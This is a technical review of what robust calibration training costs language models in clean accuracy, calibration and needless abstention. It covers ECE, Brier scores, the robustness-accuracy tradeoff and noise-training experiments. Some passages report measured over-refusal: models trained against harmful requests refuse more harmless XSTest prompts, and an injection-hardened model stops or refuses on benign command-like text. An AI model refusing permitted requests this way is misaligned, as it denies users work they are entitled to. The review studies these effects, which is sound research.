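# What robust calibration training costs a language model on clean and mildly noisy text

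## What robust calibration training is and how its costs are measured

Robust calibration training teaches a language model to match its confidence to its accuracy when the input contains typos, odd wording or deliberate tampering. During training, the model receives perturbations, which are inputs altered without changing the right answer. If the training works, answers the model gives with 80% confidence are right about 80% of the time on both clean and perturbed text.

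Most text that people send to a model is clean or has only small errors, so the training's effect on such text matters. Few studies have measured this effect directly. Much of the evidence comes from training that aims at accuracy under perturbation and ignores confidence, from image classifiers, or from models that had no such training, and a number measured in one of these settings may not hold in another.

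*DisCal* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the case for such training with an experiment on school mathematics problems. The experiment changed one character in each of a random 30% of the non-numerical words, so that "divided" might become "diided". This left the numbers and the correct answers unchanged. The accuracy of a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model from DeepSeek, with no special preparation for typos, fell from 85.7% to 59.1%. Its expected calibration error (ECE), the average distance between confidence and accuracy, rose from 9.7% to 35.8%. Accuracy fell by 26.6 points and ECE rose by 26.1, as one would expect if confidence had hardly changed. If the model was overconfident at every level, its mean confidence was about 95% on both the clean and the misspelt problems. The effect of typos can be much smaller. In *Can the Confidence and Decisions of System 1 Models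 Be Trusted?* (2026), heavy typos raised one small model's ECE by only 3 points, with an interval that includes zero.

### Confidence, calibration and the direction of the error

A model's confidence is the probability it gives to its own answer being right. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026) surveys two ways of obtaining it. It can be read from the probabilities the model assigns to its output, or the model can state it in words, as a percentage or a phrase like "highly likely". The two can disagree. According to work covered in the survey, training on human preferences may hurt the calibration of the output probabilities, while the same kind of model can sometimes state a more reliable figure in words. A cost that appears in one measure of confidence may therefore be absent in the other.

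A model is calibrated if, for every confidence level $c$,

$$P(\text{correct} \mid \text{confidence} = c) = c.$$

This is a statement about groups of answers, since any single answer is simply right or wrong. To estimate how far a model departs from it, researchers sort $n$ test answers into $B$ bins of similar confidence, usually 10 to 20 of them, and compute

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b=1}^{B} \frac{n_b}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}_b - \mathrm{conf}_b\bigr|,$$

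where $n_b$ is the number of answers in bin $b$, and $\mathrm{acc}_b$ and $\mathrm{conf}_b$ are their accuracy and mean confidence.

*A comprehensive review of classifier probability calibration metrics* (Lane, 2025) lists seven well-known faults of ECE. One is that a model that is right 60% of the time and reports 60% confidence for every answer has an ECE of zero, even though its confidence can't help anyone tell its right answers from its wrong ones. Another is that ECE falls as the test set grows, even when the model stays the same. Even with the better of the corrected versions of ECE, reliably detecting a calibration error of 10% takes at least 500 test items, and detecting an error of 2% takes about 10,000.

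The Brier score avoids bins. With $c_i$ the confidence in answer $i$, and $a_i$ equal to 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, it is

$$\mathrm{BS} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(c_i - a_i)^2.$$

A lower Brier score is better. The score penalizes poor calibration, but it also rewards a model for giving its right answers higher confidence than its wrong ones, so a model can't score well by reporting 60% every time. Because the score combines accuracy with calibration, a worse Brier score on clean text after training does not by itself show which of the two has declined.

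Neither measure shows the direction of the error. For that one needs the signed confidence gap, which is mean confidence minus mean accuracy. It is positive for an overconfident model and negative for an underconfident one. Take three invented models, each of which answers the same 1,000 questions:

| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 answers: confidence / accuracy | 95% / 85% | 75% / 85% | 95% / 85% |
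| Other 500: confidence / accuracy | 85% / 75% | 65% / 75% | 65% / 75% |
| Overall accuracy | 80% | 80% | 80% |
| Mean confidence | 90% | 70% | 80% |
| ECE | 10 points | 10 points | 10 points |
| Brier score | 0.1675 | 0.1675 | 0.1675 |
| Signed gap | +10 points | −10 points | 0 |

Models A and B have the same accuracy, ECE and Brier score. But a system that answers only when confidence is at least 80% would answer every question with model A and none with model B.

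The signed gap is not enough on its own either, because opposite errors cancel, as they do for model C. *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2025) therefore recommends reporting a signed error beside ECE. The signed gap is never larger in size than ECE, and if it is clearly smaller, the model is overconfident at some confidence levels and underconfident at others. *V-ECE* (2026) splits the calibration error into an overconfident and an underconfident part that add up to the whole, which for model C would be 5 points each.

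Real models can also have nearly the same ECE when one is overconfident and the other is underconfident. In *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, Brom (2026) tested models that choose from a list of options and return a probability for each. Two of them, both fine-tuned on clean Portuguese commands, had ECEs of 0.018 and 0.021. Brom also fitted a "temperature" to each, a single number that flattens a model's probabilities if it is above 1 and sharpens them if it is below 1. The best temperature was 1.28 for one model, which means it had been overconfident, and 0.83 for the other, which had been underconfident.

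### The main kinds of training

The simplest method is to add random noise to the training data. A program introduces typos, swaps neighbouring words or strips punctuation in some of the examples, without regard to the model, and leaves the correct labels unchanged.

Training on worst-case perturbations is more aggressive. For each example $x$ with label $y$, the procedure searches a set $\Delta(x)$ of permitted changes for the one that raises the model's loss $\ell$ the most, and trains on that:

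$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\Bigl[\max_{x' \in \Delta(x)} \ell(\theta; x', y)\Bigr].$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's weights. *Sensitivity-Uncertainty Alignment in Large Language Models* (Hiremath and Hiremath, 2026) points out that this objective does not explicitly enforce calibration under perturbation, so it trains the model for robustness and only incidentally for calibration.

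A third approach keeps the ordinary loss on clean examples and adds a penalty for changes in the model's output when the input is perturbed. In *Too Sharp, Too Sure* (2026), part of the penalty is the divergence between the output probabilities on the clean input and on its worst-case version. Other work uses paraphrases instead of worst-case versions. Consistency alone can help calibration. In *Guarding the Meaning* (2025), training safety filters to treat paraphrases alike cut their ECE by up to 40%, even though the training did not optimise for calibration.

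Hiremath and Hiremath aim at confidence directly, which makes their method robust calibration training in the full sense. To the task loss and a consistency penalty they add a third term,

$$\bigl[\,S(x) - \lambda H(x)\,\bigr]_+ ,$$

where $S(x)$ is the average change in the output under perturbation, $H(x)$ is the entropy of the output (how widely the model spreads its probability over the possible answers), $\lambda$ sets the exchange rate between them, and the subscript means that negative values count as zero. The model pays if its answers wobble more than its stated uncertainty accounts for. The term is one-sided: it penalises too little uncertainty and never too much. Within this objective, only the ordinary task loss pushes back against a model that becomes needlessly unsure.

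Finally, one can leave the model unchanged and fit a separate calibrator, a small second model that turns signals from the first into a confidence score. Zhang and colleagues' calibrator has three learned parameters. Unlike the other approaches, which all change the model's weights, this one cannot lower clean accuracy, because the model's answers stay the same.

### Three costs

The most familiar drawback is lost clean accuracy. This is an ordinarily trained model's accuracy minus the robustly trained model's accuracy, both measured on unperturbed test inputs from the same source as the training data.

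A model is underconfident on clean text when its mean confidence there is lower than its accuracy, which makes the signed gap negative. Lowering confidence can improve calibration or go too far. If a model with 80% accuracy goes from 90% mean confidence to 82%, its calibration has improved, but at 72% it has become underconfident. The gap also stays the same if accuracy and confidence both fall by 5 points, so a study has to report mean confidence and accuracy as well as the gap to distinguish underconfidence from lost accuracy.

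The remaining cost is needless abstention on benign noise, which is errors or unusual phrasing that a real writer produces without meaning to mislead, such as a dropped article or a misspelt word. An abstention is needless if the system would have answered correctly but declined, either because its confidence was below a threshold or because the model wrote a refusal. Counting these cases requires recording and marking the withheld answers, because a count of all refusals would include those where the answer would have been wrong.

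### What a fair comparison needs

Each of these costs is a difference between the robustly trained model and a baseline trained the same way without the perturbations, so measuring it requires training both. Brom ran the same fine-tuning recipe twice, once on clean examples and once with half of the examples passed through a random noise operator. If the robust model had also trained for longer, or started from a different checkpoint, the comparison would mix those effects with the effect of the noise. The comparison also depends on how the noisy examples are introduced. Replacing clean examples with noisy ones leaves the model with less clean text to learn from, while adding noisy copies gives it more training overall.

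Both models should then be scored separately on clean and perturbed text, as in *Robust Biomedical Publication Type and Study Design Classification with Knowledge-Guided Perturbations* (2026). In *Discovery of Hidden Miscalibration Regimes*, Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2026) examined twelve language models on four benchmarks and found that miscalibration commonly varies with the kind of input, in ways that an overall score can conceal. For example, a robustly trained model that is underconfident on clean text and overconfident on noisy text could appear well calibrated when the two are pooled.

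The two models should also answer the same test items, because comparing them item by item makes the estimated difference in accuracy much more precise. Suppose two models each get about 90% of 1,000 questions right. If they answered different questions, the 95% interval for the difference would be about 2.6 points either way. If they answered the same questions, and only one model was right on 4% of them, the interval would be about 1.2 points either way, which is narrow enough to distinguish a 2-point loss from no loss.

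The sample size is the number of original items, no matter how many perturbed copies are made of each. *A Layer-wise Study of How Style Rewriting Breaks the Calibration* (2026) tests fake-news detectors on four rewritten versions of the same articles, and rightly treats the number of articles as the sample size. The biomedical study ran paired t-tests over 1,000 random resamples of its test set. This treats each resample as a new observation, so almost any difference will become significant with enough resamples. The spread of the resampled differences is a safer guide.

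Training is partly random because a seed determines the order of the examples, the noise and some starting weights. Two runs of the same training method can differ by as much as the effect under study, so a fair comparison repeats both versions with several seeds. Brom averaged over three seeds, which is better than using one but gives only a rough idea of how much results vary between runs.

A non-inferiority test can show whether clean accuracy is "no worse" after training. The researcher fixes a margin before seeing the data, and claims "no worse" only if the whole 95% interval for the loss in accuracy lies below that margin. A common mistake is to conclude that training does not reduce accuracy because no significant drop was found. An interval that runs from a loss of 3 points to a gain of 2 includes zero, but it is also compatible with a serious loss.

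Brom's margin is 2 points, based on the size of difference that a test of about 2,000 items can detect. Brom says it is not based on any estimate of the harm a mistake does. The margin is generous for a model with 95% accuracy, since a drop to 93% means 40% more wrong answers. Brom therefore recommends a smaller margin when a wrong action would be much worse than a human review.

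## Why training on worst-case perturbations lowers clean accuracy

The loss of clean accuracy is best documented in image classifiers. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) collected 186 published models trained on worst-case perturbations and matched all but two with an ordinarily trained model of the same or a related architecture. The robust models were on average 3.5 to 17.5 percentage points less accurate on clean images, depending on the dataset and the kind of perturbation. Only two were more accurate than their ordinary counterparts, both by less than half a point. Bunzel took the ordinary models' accuracies from published sources and did not retrain the models, so other differences in training may account for part of the gap.

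There are three main explanations for the drop in clean accuracy. The model may have to stop using cues that predict well but are easily disturbed. It may underfit because it has to fit many versions of each example. Or some perturbations may change the right answer, so that the model trains on wrong labels. It matters which is true, because a larger model might reduce underfitting and a better filter might remove wrong labels, but neither would help if the fragile cues hold information not available elsewhere.

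### Cues that an attacker can reverse

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, made the argument about fragile cues precise with a simple model of data. Each example has a label $y$, which is $+1$ or $-1$ with equal probability, and $d+1$ features:

$$x_1 = \begin{cases} y & \text{with probability } p \\ -y & \text{with probability } 1-p \end{cases} \qquad x_2, \dots, x_{d+1} \sim \mathcal{N}(\eta y, 1).$$

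The strong feature $x_1$ equals the label with probability $p$, say 95%. Each of the $d$ weak features is a noisy number with standard deviation 1 and a mean of $\eta$ in one class and $-\eta$ in the other. If $d$ is 10,000 and $\eta$ is 0.03, the sign of a single weak feature matches the label only about 51% of the time. But the average of all 10,000 has a standard deviation of 0.01, so its mean is three standard deviations from zero and its sign matches the label 99.9% of the time. A classifier that averages the weak features is therefore more accurate than one that uses only the strong feature.

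Now suppose an attacker can shift every feature by up to $2\eta$, which is 0.06 here. This is tiny compared with the noise in each feature and far too little to turn the strong feature from $+1$ into $-1$. But it can move the average of the weak features from 0.03 to −0.03, which makes the classifier that relies on them wrong 99.9% of the time.

A cleverer combination of the features can't escape this. Tsipras and colleagues proved that if a classifier's clean accuracy is at least $1-\delta$, its robust accuracy (its accuracy when the attacker picks the worst permitted perturbation) is at most

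$$\frac{p}{1-p}\,\delta.$$

To see why, take $p = 0.95$ and treat the pooled weak features as always right on clean data. The strong feature then contradicts them in 5% of clean examples, and in those cases the weak features are right. Under attack the contradiction appears in 95% of examples, and there the strong feature is right. A clean conflict and an attacked one look exactly alike, so the classifier has to settle both in the same way:

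| Share of conflicts settled by the weak features | Clean accuracy | Highest possible robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 95% |
| 20% | 96% | 76% |
| 80% | 99% | 19% |
| All | 100% | 0% |

Raising clean accuracy from 95% to 99% lowers robust accuracy by 76 points. Tsipras and colleagues also proved that, for a standard type of linear classifier, training on worst-case perturbations leads to 95% accuracy on both measures. The classifier gives up 4 or 5 points of clean accuracy to become robust, and more data would not recover them, because the bound follows from the distribution and not from the sample size.

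In the same example, a classifier that uses only the strong feature and always reports 95% confidence is calibrated on both clean and attacked inputs. A classifier that follows the weak features when they conflict with the strong one can't be calibrated on both. Its answer is right when the conflict occurs in clean data and wrong when an attacker created it, but it reports the same confidence in both cases. So if data really had this form, keeping a model calibrated under worst-case perturbations would also require giving up the weak features and some clean accuracy.

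In text, the weak features would be details of wording, such as the choice between near-synonyms, spelling or punctuation. Each is only weak evidence of the answer, but a long text has hundreds of them. In *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (Jia, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2019), for example, an ordinarily trained classifier of film reviews labelled a review containing "I've finally found a movie worse than" as negative, but switched to positive when "discovered" replaced "found".

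The analogy is loose because Tsipras and colleagues' attacker can shift every weak feature, while someone attacking a text can only swap words that have acceptable substitutes. About half of the 50,000 words in Jia and colleagues' vocabulary had none. An attacker could therefore reverse only some of the weak cues in a text, so the bound does not apply to text without changes.

Experiments on image models can help test whether fragile cues account for the loss. *Natural Jammers* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compared an ordinary and a robust version of the same network on 50,000 clean images. The ordinary version was right on 76.2% and the robust one on 70.4%. Only the ordinary model was right on 10.0% of the images, and only the robust model was right on another 4.3%, which accounts for the gap of 5.7 points. When the researchers filtered out fine detail, the ordinary model's accuracy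 on the first of these groups fell from 100% to 23.7%, as one would expect if it had relied on fragile cues there. However, these were probably borderline images, which a model might get wrong after almost any disturbance. Fragile cues may also have led the ordinary model to wrong answers in the second group, although any two separately trained models will disagree on some images.

### Whether the loss is unavoidable

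Researchers accept the theorem but disagree about whether real data fit its assumptions. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, includes an informal version of the theorem as a standard result.

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) argue in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness* that accuracy and robustness don't have to conflict. They measured the distance between each image and the nearest image of another class in four datasets. Apart from a handful of duplicated or very noisy images, the smallest distance was at least three times the usual size of a worst-case perturbation. In CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the smallest distance was 0.21, and the usual perturbation is 0.031.

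If all classes lie at least $2r$ apart, a classifier can be perfectly accurate and withstand every perturbation smaller than $r$ by assigning each input to the nearest class. A clean input is at least $2r$ from every other class, so such a perturbation leaves it less than $r$ from its own class and more than $r$ from the rest, and the answer stays the same. Tsipras and colleagues' data don't meet this condition, because noise in the weak features makes the two classes overlap. Their attacker is also strong enough to move the weak features the whole distance from one class mean to the other.

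Yang and colleagues therefore blame the training methods. On CIFAR-10, worst-case training lowered clean test accuracy from 93.8% to 83.5%, even though the robust network got 99.8% of the clean training images right, so it generalised poorly. Dropout, a standard remedy for poor generalisation that switches off random parts of the network during training, raised clean test accuracy to 85.2%, recovering less than a fifth of the loss. On a dataset of house numbers, with another robust method, dropout raised clean accuracy from 92.4% to 95.2%, closing most of the gap to the 96.7% of an ordinary network with dropout.

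Training may also fail to find a good classifier even when one exists. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) presents a "No Free Robustness" theorem about a family of data distributions. For each distribution, a perfectly robust classifier exists and an algorithm can learn a perfectly accurate one from samples, but this does not guarantee that any algorithm can learn a robust one. Tsipras and colleagues had already pointed out that even where a perfect robust classifier exists, actual models may rely on fragile cues for their accuracy and lose some of it when they can no longer use them.

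The separation argument is harder to make for text, which has no obvious equivalent of the distance between two images. When Jia and colleagues linked every word to its permitted substitutes, those to their own substitutes, and so on, 19,122 of the 50,000 words ended up in a single group that contained "good", "bad", "excellent" and "terrible". An attacker who may replace each word only once can't follow these links from "good" to "bad". Still, a series of small changes that each look harmless can reverse the meaning, so the classes may not be far apart.

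*Understanding and Mitigating the Tradeoff Between Robustness and Accuracy* (Raghunathan, Xie and colleagues, 2020) shows that with too little training data, clean accuracy can fall even when a perfect robust model exists, the model class contains it and every label is correct. In one small example, a linear model has three weights, and training picks the smallest weights that fit the data. The true weights are (1, 0, 0), and the only training input is (0, 0, 1), whose correct output is 0, so training returns (0, 0, 0). When the input (1, 1, 0) is added with its correct output of 1, the smallest weights that fit both examples are (½, ½, 0). The first weight is now closer to its true value, but the second is no longer correct. The added example makes the model less accurate on test data if the second feature's variance there is more than three times the first's.

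Robust self-training can reduce this loss of clean accuracy. An ordinary model first labels a large set of unlabelled inputs, and a new model then trains on worst-case perturbations of these and of the original examples. For linear regression without noise, this provably removes the loss completely. *Adversarial Training Can Hurt Generalization* (2019) found that self-training removed most of the loss in a toy problem. On CIFAR-10, ordinary training gave 95.2% clean accuracy, worst-case training 87.3%, and robust self-training with 500,000 extra images 91.8%. Part of that recovery comes from the extra images, which also raised the accuracy of ordinary training to 96.4%. When both models use the same data, the robust model's clean accuracy is 7.9 points lower than the ordinary model's without the extra images and 4.6 points lower with them.

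If a shortage of data causes the drop in clean accuracy, more data should shrink it, as Raghunathan and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. But Tsipras and colleagues had seen almost the reverse on handwritten digits, where worst-case training improved clean accuracy when examples were few and reduced it when they were plentiful. Both results can be true. Raghunathan and colleagues cite a theoretical analysis by Min and others in which the drop first grows with the amount of data and then disappears if perturbations are small, but remains even with unlimited data if they are large enough to change the right answer. Language models train on far more data than these image models did, which is one reason to ask whether pretraining shrinks the drop.

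The effect on clean accuracy also depends on the kind of perturbation. When Raghunathan and colleagues trained on the worst of ten random rotations and shifts of each image, clean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 95.0%. Real photographs are often slightly tilted or off-centre, so a model that copes with such changes may also do better on ordinary pictures.

### Too many versions of each example

Jia and colleagues' experiments on text give the clearest case of underfitting, though they are now mainly of historical interest because the networks were small and had no language-model pretraining. Their attacker could replace every word in a text with one of up to eight near neighbours. A typical IMDB film review has about $10^{31}$ such versions, too many to train on one by one.

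Certified training uses a guaranteed upper limit on the loss. The network represents each word as a vector, or list of numbers. For each position in the text, the method draws a box around the vectors of all words permitted there. It then calculates how far the output could move if each vector lay anywhere in its box, and trains the network to keep even the worst outcome acceptable. The boxes also contain many points that match no real word, so the network has to withstand more than a real attacker could do.

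On IMDB, clean accuracy fell from 89% to 81%, while accuracy under attack rose from 8% to 75%. On SNLI, where the task is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, clean accuracy fell from 83% to 79%, and accuracy under attack rose from about 41% to 75%. The robust IMDB network classified only 86% of its clean training reviews correctly, less than the 89% the ordinary network achieved on reviews it had never seen. Making the robust network wider or deeper did not help. Jia and colleagues note that a large enough network should still be able to fit such data, and suggest that better optimisation or tighter limits might help. The loss of clean accuracy may therefore be due to the loose boxes as much as to the number of real variants.

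This is the opposite of what Yang and colleagues saw on CIFAR-10, where the robust network fitted its training images almost perfectly but failed on new ones. Clean accuracy can therefore drop because a model fits its training data poorly or because it generalizes poorly, and readers can tell which happened only if a study reports accuracy on the training data.

Later methods that covered a whole region of substitute words had similar losses in clean accuracy. In *Improving Robustness of Language Models from a Geometry-aware Perspective*, Zhu, Gu and colleagues (2022) tested two methods that train on mixtures of the substitutes' vectors, using BERT, a pretrained language model from 2018. On short film-review sentences, clean accuracy fell from 92.4% to 87.2% and 86.6% with the two methods. On IMDB, it fell from 91.2% to about 86%. Under a common word-substitution attack on IMDB, both models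 also did worse than the one with no robustness training.

### Perturbations that change the right answer

Replacing a word in a review can change what the review means. In *Impact of Adversarial Training on Robustness and Generalizability of Language Models*, Altinisik, Sajjad and colleagues (2022) think this explains much of the loss of clean accuracy in text. They fine-tuned a small BERT model on two sets of film reviews, IMDB and the smaller MR. They trained some versions on reviews in which an attack had replaced words, and others on the original reviews with the word vectors shifted slightly. An algorithm can compute a harmful shift without searching through possible words, and a very small shift is unlikely to change the meaning.

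| Training | Clean accuracy, IMDB | Clean accuracy, MR | Successful attacks, IMDB | Successful attacks, MR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.5% | 85.3% | 63.8% | 62.0% |
| Replaced words (three methods) | 92.6–92.7% | 83.6–84.6% | 49.2–59.5% | 56.1–57.2% |
| Shifted vectors, worst-case loss | 93.8% | 86.6% | 66.2% | 60.5% |
| Shifted vectors, consistency penalty | 93.2% | 86.5% | 71.4% | 61.5% |

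Replacing words lowered clean accuracy by about 1 point, while shifting vectors raised it in three of four cases. The differences were larger on Yelp reviews of restaurants and businesses, which none of the models had trained on. After training on MR, the ordinary model scored 87.1% on Yelp, the three word-replacement models scored 80.4% to 83.6%, and the model trained with worst-case vector shifts scored 88.2%. But the consistency version, which had done well on MR, dropped to 81.8%.

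This fits the wrong-label explanation but doesn't prove it. The vector shifts were very small, and the last two columns of the table show that they gave almost no protection against word-swapping attacks. On IMDB they even made the model more vulnerable. They may therefore have preserved clean accuracy only because they were easier for the model to handle. Altinisik and colleagues also trained on reviews rewritten with the whole text in view, for example by translating them into another language and back. These rewrites are less likely to change the meaning, and they left clean accuracy almost unchanged. On IMDB, back-translation cut the attack success rate to 41.6%, lower than any of the word-replacement methods did, which is better evidence for their view.

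A more drastic experiment by Zhu and colleagues is harder to interpret. They replaced words in short review sentences until an ordinary model changed its answer, kept the original labels, and trained a new model on only these sentences. It learned them almost perfectly, but its accuracy on clean sentences was about 15%. Restoring just the last word changed in each sentence made the ordinary model right again. When they trained a model on these restored versions, accuracy on clean sentences returned to about 93%.

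With only two possible labels, guessing would give about 50% accuracy, so at 15% the new model had learned something close to the opposite of the right rule. Random label errors would not do that. Either the replacements had reversed the sentiment of many sentences, or they had reversed the fragile cues and the new model learned those cues backwards, which would roughly fit Tsipras and colleagues' model. People would have to relabel the altered sentences to determine which happened. In practice the danger is much smaller, because training sets normally keep the clean examples too. When Zhu and colleagues trained on the altered sentences and the originals together, clean accuracy was 92.2%, compared with 92.4% on the originals alone.

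A language model can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy. One method shifts the word vectors over 30 search steps, with no limit on the total size of the shift. On IMDB, it raised BERT's clean accuracy from 91.2% to 92.3% and its accuracy under a word-substitution attack from 30.7% to 49.8%. The attack still fooled the model on nearly half of all reviews, so clean accuracy could still fall at higher levels of robustness.

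### Measurements on current language models

Recent work such as *Evaluating and Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models* (2026) still lists lower clean accuracy as a drawback of worst-case training. But most new measurements come from training that makes models safer or more secure, not from training that keeps their answers correct when the wording changes.

In *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs*, Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues (2026) trained two open models to refuse harmful requests even under worst-case shifts of their word vectors. On MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, Llama3-8B's accuracy went from 63.8% to between 61.2% and 63.9%, depending on the training method, and Qwen2.5-14B's went from 78.9% to between 77.3% and 78.7%. With the method the paper proposes, Qwen's accuracy fell further on a set of easy science questions, from 86.2% to 81.6%.

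The models' compliance with harmless requests fell far more than their MMLU accuracy. On XSTest, which checks whether a model refuses harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones, Llama's compliance fell from 66% to about 45%, and Qwen's from 75% to between 39% and 54%. This difference fits the way the models were trained. Hu and colleagues perturbed only harmful requests, and penalised the model for drifting from its original behaviour in ordinary conversations. This largely protected performance on general questions, and the damage fell on requests close to those the model had learned to refuse. Robust calibration training perturbs the ordinary questions themselves, so it may lower accuracy on them by more than the small losses seen on MMLU.

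*PIPETTE* (2026) reports that fine-tuning a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to resist malicious instructions hidden in the material it reads also lowered its success on clean tasks, from 61.9% to 49.5% with one set of training data and to 53.6% with another. With only 97 tasks, these are losses of 12 and 8 tasks, so their true size is uncertain. The suggested cause is that the model learns to refuse or stop partway whenever harmless material contains a sentence phrased as a command. This resembles losing a fragile cue, because a command in a document is often a legitimate part of the task, but an attacker can imitate it.

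The closest recent comparison to the one needed to evaluate robust calibration training comes from computer code. *Improving the Robustness of Large Language Models for Code Tasks* (2026) compares three versions of the same models: unmodified, fine-tuned on clean data, and fine-tuned on data with various perturbations. On clean tests they solved 26.1%, 30.9% and 29.9% of the problems on average. For DeepSeek-Coder, the strongest of the models named, the figures were 49.4%, 51.5% and 50.0%. Fine-tuning on perturbed data therefore lowered clean accuracy by 1 to 1.5 points relative to fine-tuning on clean data. It still raised accuracy relative to the unmodified models, so a comparison with those alone would have missed the loss.

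## What random noise in training does to clean accuracy

A random typo usually does less harm than one chosen to fool the model, and training on random typos should also reduce clean accuracy less. Tsipras and colleagues' model of data shows why. Their attacker reverses the sign of the average of 10,000 weak features by shifting them all by 0.06 in the same direction. If each feature instead shifts up or down by 0.06 at random, the shifts nearly cancel and the average typically moves by only 0.0006. A classifier that relies on the weak features is still right 99.9% of the time, so training on this noise doesn't teach it to ignore them.

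Much stronger noise does lower clean accuracy. Suppose every weak feature receives random noise with a standard deviation of 1.5, which is 25 times the attacker's shift. The average of the weak features then matches the label only about 95% of the time, no better than the strong feature. The best classifier for this noisy data gives the weak features less weight, so it sometimes follows the strong feature in clean examples where the weak ones are right. Its clean accuracy is about 99.6%, roughly 0.4 points below the best possible.

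Mild noise may even help. Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, start from a 1995 result by Bishop that noise in training acts as a form of regularisation, meaning that it discourages overfitting. For a model that already fits its data well and has squared error as its loss, adding noise $\delta$ with variance $\sigma^2$ to each input feature has approximately this effect:

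$$\mathbb{E}_\delta\bigl[(f(x+\delta)-y)^2\bigr] \approx (f(x)-y)^2 + \sigma^2\,\lVert\nabla f(x)\rVert^2.$$

The last term penalises a model whose output $f(x)$ changes steeply with its input. This helps if the steepness comes from overfitting, but hurts if the right answer depends on small details of the input. The penalty is proportional to the noise variance, so doubling the noise's standard deviation quadruples the penalty.

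A typo can change a language model's input a lot, because models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and a misspelt word often breaks into unrelated pieces. Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026), in *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, found that replacing characters disturbed the token sequence 4 to 10 times as much as dropping words at the same rate. Noise that looks mild to a person can therefore be strong for the model. Even so, training with noise improved accuracy under noise by up to 19% in their experiments and preserved clean performance. As early as 2018, Belinkov and Bisk showed that typos and scrambled letters badly damaged the output of translation systems that read text character by character.

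### When random noise still has a cost

Noise can turn one word into another. In Portuguese, "é" means "is" and "e" means "and", so dropping the accent merges them. Suppose clean text contains "e" $a$ times and "é" $b$ times, and training drops the accents in a share $q$ of the examples. The model then sees $a$ cases of "e" that mean "and" and $qb$ that mean "is". If it judged by the word alone, it would misread a clean "e" only if $qb$ were larger than $a$. Keeping more examples clean makes this less likely, and the rest of the sentence usually shows which meaning is right. But the altered words can still lower the model's confidence on a clean "e", even where its answer stays right.

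To see how the share of noisy examples matters, Alajrami and colleagues fine-tuned four models on about 123,000 instructions with responses, and perturbed none, a quarter, half, three quarters or all of the instructions. They used six kinds of noise: misspelling, shuffling, deleting, replacing or inserting words, and removing function words such as "the". Except for the removal of function words, each kind affected about 25% of the words in an instruction. The responses stayed the same. The clean scores of Llama-3.1-8B show no steady decline:

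| Instructions perturbed in training | MMLU (broad exam) | BBH (reasoning tasks) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 65.8% | 64.5% | 56.3% |
| 0% | 65.8% | 63.0% | 58.4% |
| 25% | 65.9% | 66.0% | 58.5% |
| 50% | 65.9% | 62.7% | 58.2% |
| 75% | 65.7% | 62.9% | 57.4% |
| 100% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 58.4% |

The BBH scores vary by more than 3 points but don't follow the share of noise, so the variation probably comes from differences between runs. The MMLU column is weak evidence, because fine-tuning on clean instructions did not change that score either. The models were trained for only one pass over the data with LoRA, which adds small trainable matrices to a model and leaves its original weights fixed. This training also added little robustness. When Alajrami and colleagues perturbed all the MMLU test instructions, the model trained on clean instructions scored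 60.7% and the one trained only on perturbed instructions scored 61.2%.

Even instructions with missing or wrong words did no harm. In one example, "the given paragraph" became "the previous paragraph". The model could often infer the task because the text to be rewritten and the correct response were both still there. Noise that removed the evidence for the answer would be a harder test.

### Brom's experiment with noisy commands

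Brom trained Laya, a model with 322 million parameters, with and without noise. Laya reads a command to a voice assistant and picks what the user wants from five options. For the version trained with noise, half of the training commands were altered. The changes included keyboard typos (a neighbouring key, or a missing, doubled or transposed letter), swapped neighbouring words, removal of capitals and punctuation, removal of accents, and a mixture of all of these. Brom trained both versions with three seeds and compared them on the same test commands in Portuguese and English.

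On clean text, the noise-trained model was 0.3 points more accurate in both languages, with 95% intervals of −0.1 to 0.8 points in Portuguese and −0.2 to 0.8 in English. On text with the mixed noise, including typos in 10% of words, accuracy rose by 1.6 points in Portuguese (0.7 to 2.4) and by 0.8 in English (0.1 to 1.5). Portuguese accuracy rose from 93.0% to 94.6%, compared with 96.4% on clean text, so the training recovered about half of the accuracy lost to noise.

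Brom's margin for "no worse" was 2 points. The largest loss inside either interval is 0.2 points, so the result would also have passed a margin of half a point, though it rests on only three seeds.

The noise was also milder than it sounds. Half the training commands received it, but they were already in lower case, so the operator that removes capitals and punctuation probably left many of them almost unchanged. The experiment is therefore weak evidence about the effect of changed casing. Because Brom fine-tuned only on Portuguese, the English figures measure how well the training transfers to another language, which may explain the smaller gain in English.

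Brom reports no clean calibration figures for the noise-trained model in the main text or the appendices. The model's clean accuracy held up, but its confidence in the same answers could have risen or fallen, so the experiment doesn't show how noise training affects clean calibration.

A separate experiment shows what can happen when no clean examples remain. Brom trained Laya to tell fake from real Portuguese news, once on the original articles and once on articles with all punctuation and capitals removed:

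| Training text | Accuracy on original text | Accuracy without punctuation or capitals |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.3% | 60.6% |
| Without punctuation or capitals | 90.9% | 93.1% |

The second model lost 7.4 points on the original text. About 5 appear to come from the missing information, since the model reached only 93.1% even on stripped text. The other 2 may be because it never saw punctuation in these articles during training. The ordinary model lost 34.3 points when punctuation was removed from the test articles, but only 0.7 with lower case, 0.4 with missing accents and 0.5 with typos.

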